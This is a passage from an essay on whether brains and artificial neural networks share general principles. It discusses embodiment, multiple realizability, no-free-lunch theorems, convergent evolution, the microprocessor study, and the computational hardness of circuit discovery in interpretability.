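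The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body inevitably shapes what the brain does, and that models should include feedback and biomechanics. Feedback matters because an animal's movements change what it senses next. The essay about Borges's map says that a network could in principle learn all these effects from enough recordings, but that this would probably be intractable in practice because the effects depend on attention, the state of the body and perhaps the animal's whole history. Some researchers are therefore working on models that include the brain, the body and the world together.

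The body probably matters more in some parts of the brain than in others. It makes little difference to how a V4 neuron responds to a photograph while the monkey holds its gaze still, but it could make a large difference in the motor cortex. In Wang and colleagues' network model of the mouse visual cortex, removing the part that corrects for the mouse's point of view reduced accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the part that takes in running and pupil size reduced it by 2.8%.

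Those small losses may understate the body's importance. The mouse's movements couldn't change the videos it watched. The model also received eye position and running as inputs, and never had to predict where the mouse would look or when it would run. A fairer test would let the mouse's movements change what it sees, as they do outside the laboratory, and require the model to predict both neural activity and the next movement.

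## Could there be no general theory to find?

Better experiments could fix many of the problems described so far, such as models that leave out the body. But some critics suspect that brains and artificial networks share no interesting principles, or that researchers could never find any they do share by taking networks apart.

### Multiple realizability

In the 1960s, many philosophers expected each kind of mental state to turn out to be a kind of brain state. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that octopuses presumably feel pain too, although their brains differ greatly from ours. If pain were a physical state, every creature in pain would have to share it. Putnam thought pain was much more likely to be a functional state, defined by its typical causes and effects. In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to scientific laws, including Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. Money can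 be coins, paper or shells, so nobody could restate the law in terms of physics.

If intelligence is like money, understanding a circuit in an artificial network gives researchers no reason to expect the same circuit in a brain. But Fodor's argument still allows general laws. Economists can study money without studying metal, and a law about learning could likewise hold for anything that learns. The equations that explain why children and networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones may be an example, since that order can stay the same when the learning rule changes.

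A law about functions still needs some reason to hold across different materials. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this point in 1992 with jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who has tested only jadeite has learned little about nephrite. Similarly, "memory" might be one word for unrelated processes in a hippocampus and a transformer. Gresham's law holds for coins of any material because people hoard whichever coins are worth more. Brains and networks might follow a common law because both face a hard task with few solutions.

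In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that true cases of multiple realization are as common as Putnam and Fodor assumed. They count two systems as a case only if their physical differences change how they perform the function. In Shapiro's earlier example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't count, because both remove the cork in the same way, but two corkscrews with different lever mechanisms might. By this standard, the difference between silicon and protein may matter no more than the difference between steel and aluminium, while the clock and pizza circuits for modular addition are more like corkscrews with different mechanisms.

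The answer also depends on how finely one describes a mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists find mechanisms nested inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. They doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network, and think the best choice depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling the network's outputs or detecting deception.

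### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical result from the 1990s seems to threaten even laws about functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with a daily bowl of oatmeal, which is either tasty (T) or not (N). Each morning, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on earlier days. Over three days, there are eight possible histories. Here is how two simple learners would do if both guessed T on the first day:

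| History | Mistakes if it predicts the same as yesterday | Mistakes if it predicts the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 possible learners makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history. If the eight histories are equally likely, every learner averages 1.5 mistakes, which is no better than tossing a coin.

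The theorem generalises this to learners that see some labelled examples and must label the rest. With two possible labels, every learner A satisfies

average over all possible labellings of (share of unseen items that A gets wrong) = 1/2

where each labelling has equal weight. So no learner, whether a brain or a machine, is better than any other at every possible problem taken together. If intelligence meant learning well whatever the problem, nothing could be intelligent.

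The weak point is the equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it amounts to assuming learning is impossible, because past days then carry no information about the next. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd in any real-world situation. If the oatmeal instead has a 90% chance of being the same as the day before, the learner that predicts no change averages 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7 mistakes, while the learner that predicts a change averages 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.3.

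Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) that general learners are possible because real problems tend to produce data with low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Real datasets compress well, even though nearly all possible data are incompressible. For example, no more than about one in 500 million strings of a given length can be shortened by 30 bits or more.

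Neural networks seem to be biased towards simple patterns too, even on data they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data about airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, and a mathematical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy. GPT-3, an early large language model, was exponentially more likely to produce simple number sequences than complex ones. Untrained language models with random weights had a similar bias.

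This is good evidence that one learner can handle many real problems, but little evidence of how such a learner works inside. Edge filters and broad wave patterns are both simple, yet only the filters resemble cells in the visual cortex. To predict which of the two a system will learn, a theory needs more specific facts about the world, such as the sparseness of natural images.

Wolpert, who proved some of the original theorems, writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that showing the world isn't uniform doesn't establish which learner to use. People normally test several learning methods on held-out data and choose the most accurate one. Someone who always chose the least accurate would do just as well on average over all possible problems, and nobody has formalised the assumption about the world that makes choosing the most accurate one better. Wolpert also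 objects that people who argue from simplicity just assume a world that favours short programs.

But he also gives a formula that applies to every learner. A learner's expected performance is its average performance across all possible problems, weighted by how probable each problem is. This formula gives the 0.7 mistakes in the oatmeal example. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a general theory of intelligence, but such a theory has to describe the world as well as the learner. Simon and colleagues similarly accept that learning mechanics needs a theory of data.

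### Brains as collections of tricks

In 1977 the biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer who makes things from whatever is lying around. A brain that evolved this way might be a collection of special-purpose tricks, each with its own history. A theory of trained networks might then explain very little of it.

The brain does have some odd parts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* describes a neuron in maggots with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, whose only function is to signal how far the body has stretched. Brains also use neuromodulators, chemicals that spread widely and change how circuits behave over seconds to minutes. "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network," says Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney.

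Some of this detail has an artificial equivalent. According to Quanta Magazine, a deep network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron, so artificial units can imitate a real neuron if there are enough of them. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University found in preliminary work that networks learned better when their units fired at different rates. If variety among neurons helps artificial networks too, it may be a general principle rather than an accident of evolution.

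Convergent evolution is a stronger reply, because unrelated animals sometimes arrive at the same solution. Two freshwater fish, *Eigenmannia* in South America and *Gymnarchus* in Africa, sense objects in murky water by producing a weak electrical signal that oscillates several hundred times a second. Their ancestors evolved electric organs separately. A neighbour's signal at nearly the same frequency interferes with this sense, so fish of both species shift their own frequency away from the neighbour's. To do this, a fish has to work out whether its neighbour's frequency is higher or lower than its own.

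Let the fish's own signal have a strength of 1, and let the neighbour add a weaker signal of strength a, whose frequency differs by d. The combined signal then has approximately

strength = 1 + a cos(dt)

timing = a sin(dt)

where positive timing means that its peaks arrive early. If the neighbour's frequency is higher, the peaks arrive late while the signal is getting stronger. If it is lower, they arrive early. The fish can detect this by comparing parts of its body, because the neighbour's signal reaches some parts more strongly than others.

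Masashi Kawasaki reported in 1993 that both fish use this method, although each could in principle have compared the neighbour's signal with a copy of the command its own brain sends to the electric organ. *Eigenmannia* compares the timing in its midbrain and *Gymnarchus* in its hindbrain, so the two fish share an algorithm in Marr's sense but not all of its implementation. They aren't fully independent examples, because both inherited the basic plan of a vertebrate brain, and the comparison covers only one narrow task.

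Animals can also reach different solutions to the same problem. Barn owls and gerbils both locate sounds by the difference in arrival time between the ears. The owl has neurons tuned to many different delays, whereas the gerbil seems to compare the activity of two broadly tuned groups. But Nicol Harper and David McAlpine calculated in 2004 that the best arrangement depends on head size and sound frequency. If they are right, one theory could predict both designs.

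### Neuroscience on a microchip

There could be a general theory that current methods can't find. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this possibility on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated all 3,510 of its main transistors as it started up three video games, then analysed it as if it were a brain.

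| Method | What it recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Transistors that store values, and others that control access to the chip's small memory units, called registers | How the groups work together to compute |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | Which transistors each game needed to start | That these transistors do simple jobs such as addition |
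| Measuring what each transistor responds to | Strong responses to the brightness of the latest pixel | That the example transistors weren't directly involved in setting brightness |
| Using activity in one region to predict activity in another | That the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip stores results | That the accumulator also affects the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip carries out instructions |

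The results of disabling transistors are the easiest to misread. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and another 186 were each necessary for only one game. Those 186 mattered to only one game because the games use different basic operations when they start. No transistor is specialised for a particular game, though a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that some were Donkey Kong transistors.

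Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip isn't a brain. The chip reads each game from a separate memory, so nothing about Donkey Kong is in its wiring. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, so removing part of it may reveal more about the task than removing part of the chip would.

The study also gives no reason to doubt that complex systems can have theories, since the chip has an excellent one. Jonas and Kording say they would have done better if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, or if they had had a theory that led them to look for an adder. Interpretability researchers have isolated a single operation by training small networks on modular addition alone, but it is much harder to make a brain do only one thing.

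### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Perfect data and well-designed experiments might not be enough if the search takes too long. Suppose a researcher wants to find the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the others are removed. A network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

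Cleverer methods can avoid checking every subset, but they may not be fast enough. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that finding a circuit below a given size is NP-hard even for one input. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The problem remains hard in shallower networks, and finding an approximately smallest circuit is also hard under all five kinds of approximation they considered. Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is probably harder still. They prove similar results for finding small sets of neurons that change the output when they are removed or their activations are replaced.

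These are worst-case results. They show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but not that it would fail on the networks people train. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training, too, is NP-complete in the worst case, even for a network with three units, yet gradient descent now trains networks with billions of weights. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks could have an internal structure that makes circuits easier to find, but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often give conflicting results and find circuits that fail on new inputs. They also show that researchers could translate some of the hard problems into a standard logic puzzle for which good software already exists.

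Easier versions of the problem are often still useful. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the network's output for a given input changes, then put the last one back. For a network of 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 tests. The remaining circuit still gives the right output for that input, and removing at least one of its neurons would change that output, but it may also contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods for finding circuits automatically are solving this easier problem. It is also easy to find every neuron that responds to one set of pictures and not to another, which may be one reason researchers know of so many curve detectors and so few complete algorithms.

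Researchers looking for a general theory could mistake a small circuit they find in a network for the network's algorithm. Searches of two networks that contain the same small circuit could give quite different results just because they stopped in different places. Two unrelated networks could also look alike if researchers tested them on only a few inputs.

*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proved a related result about understanding cognition through its circuits, and connected it to the debate over whether cognitive scientists should start from mechanisms or functions. The hardness results count against a theory that requires a complete list of circuits for each system, but they don't apply to a theory like thermodynamics, which predicts the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Many interpretability researchers hope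 to build such a theory from circuits, though, so they would first need to find enough reliable examples.

### From one finding to a general claim

Even a correct description of a circuit covers only one network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* proposes rules for getting from such findings to broader claims. Under these rules, researchers should first check how much a result depends on the method. For example, copying activations from one run of a network into another can give different answers depending on how the researcher altered the input. Researchers should also treat their choice of what to study, such as neurons, directions or whole populations, as a hypothesis that could be wrong.

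Researchers then need to show that the system uses the information they have found in it. They can detect an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, some networks trained to navigate develop grid cells that aren't necessary for tracking position.

An experiment can show that a part matters without showing what it does. When researchers suddenly silence one song area in a zebra finch, the bird can't sing properly, but if they destroy the area permanently, the bird recovers. Suddenly silencing the area apparently disrupts other areas that depend on it. Language models can also partly compensate when a researcher disables an attention head, which makes the head look less important than it is. Researchers should therefore say in advance what operation they think a part performs, and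 predict what should change and what should stay the same.

Researchers also need to test how parts interact. While a mouse waits to make a movement, both sides of its brain show activity that predicts what it will do. When Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and help restore it in the other, which nobody could have learned by studying one side alone.

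Finally, researchers should look for what stays the same across networks, tasks and training runs, and change their level of description if necessary. A search of individual parts would have missed two such regularities. In language models, the algorithm a circuit carries out can remain fairly stable during training even when different parts come to implement it. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can produce different features that still lie in the same subspace.

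This last rule is the most important for a general theory, and also the easiest to abuse. If two systems differ at one level, a researcher can always move to a more abstract one until the difference disappears. At the most abstract level, brains and networks both turn inputs into outputs, but so do many other machines. The paper doesn't specify when to stop. A reasonable limit is to stop while the description still makes predictions that could turn out to be false. The description that unites the clock and pizza circuits is within this limit because it predicts a regular spacing in the neurons' responses.

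Finding the same mechanism in every artificial network wouldn't show that brains have it, since the networks may all have it because of similar training data or gradient descent. The paper therefore treats a mechanism found in a model as only a hypothesis about the world outside the model, to be tested with evidence that doesn't come from interpreting the model. For the regions that prefer stubby objects, the test was to show monkeys pictures of radios and cups.
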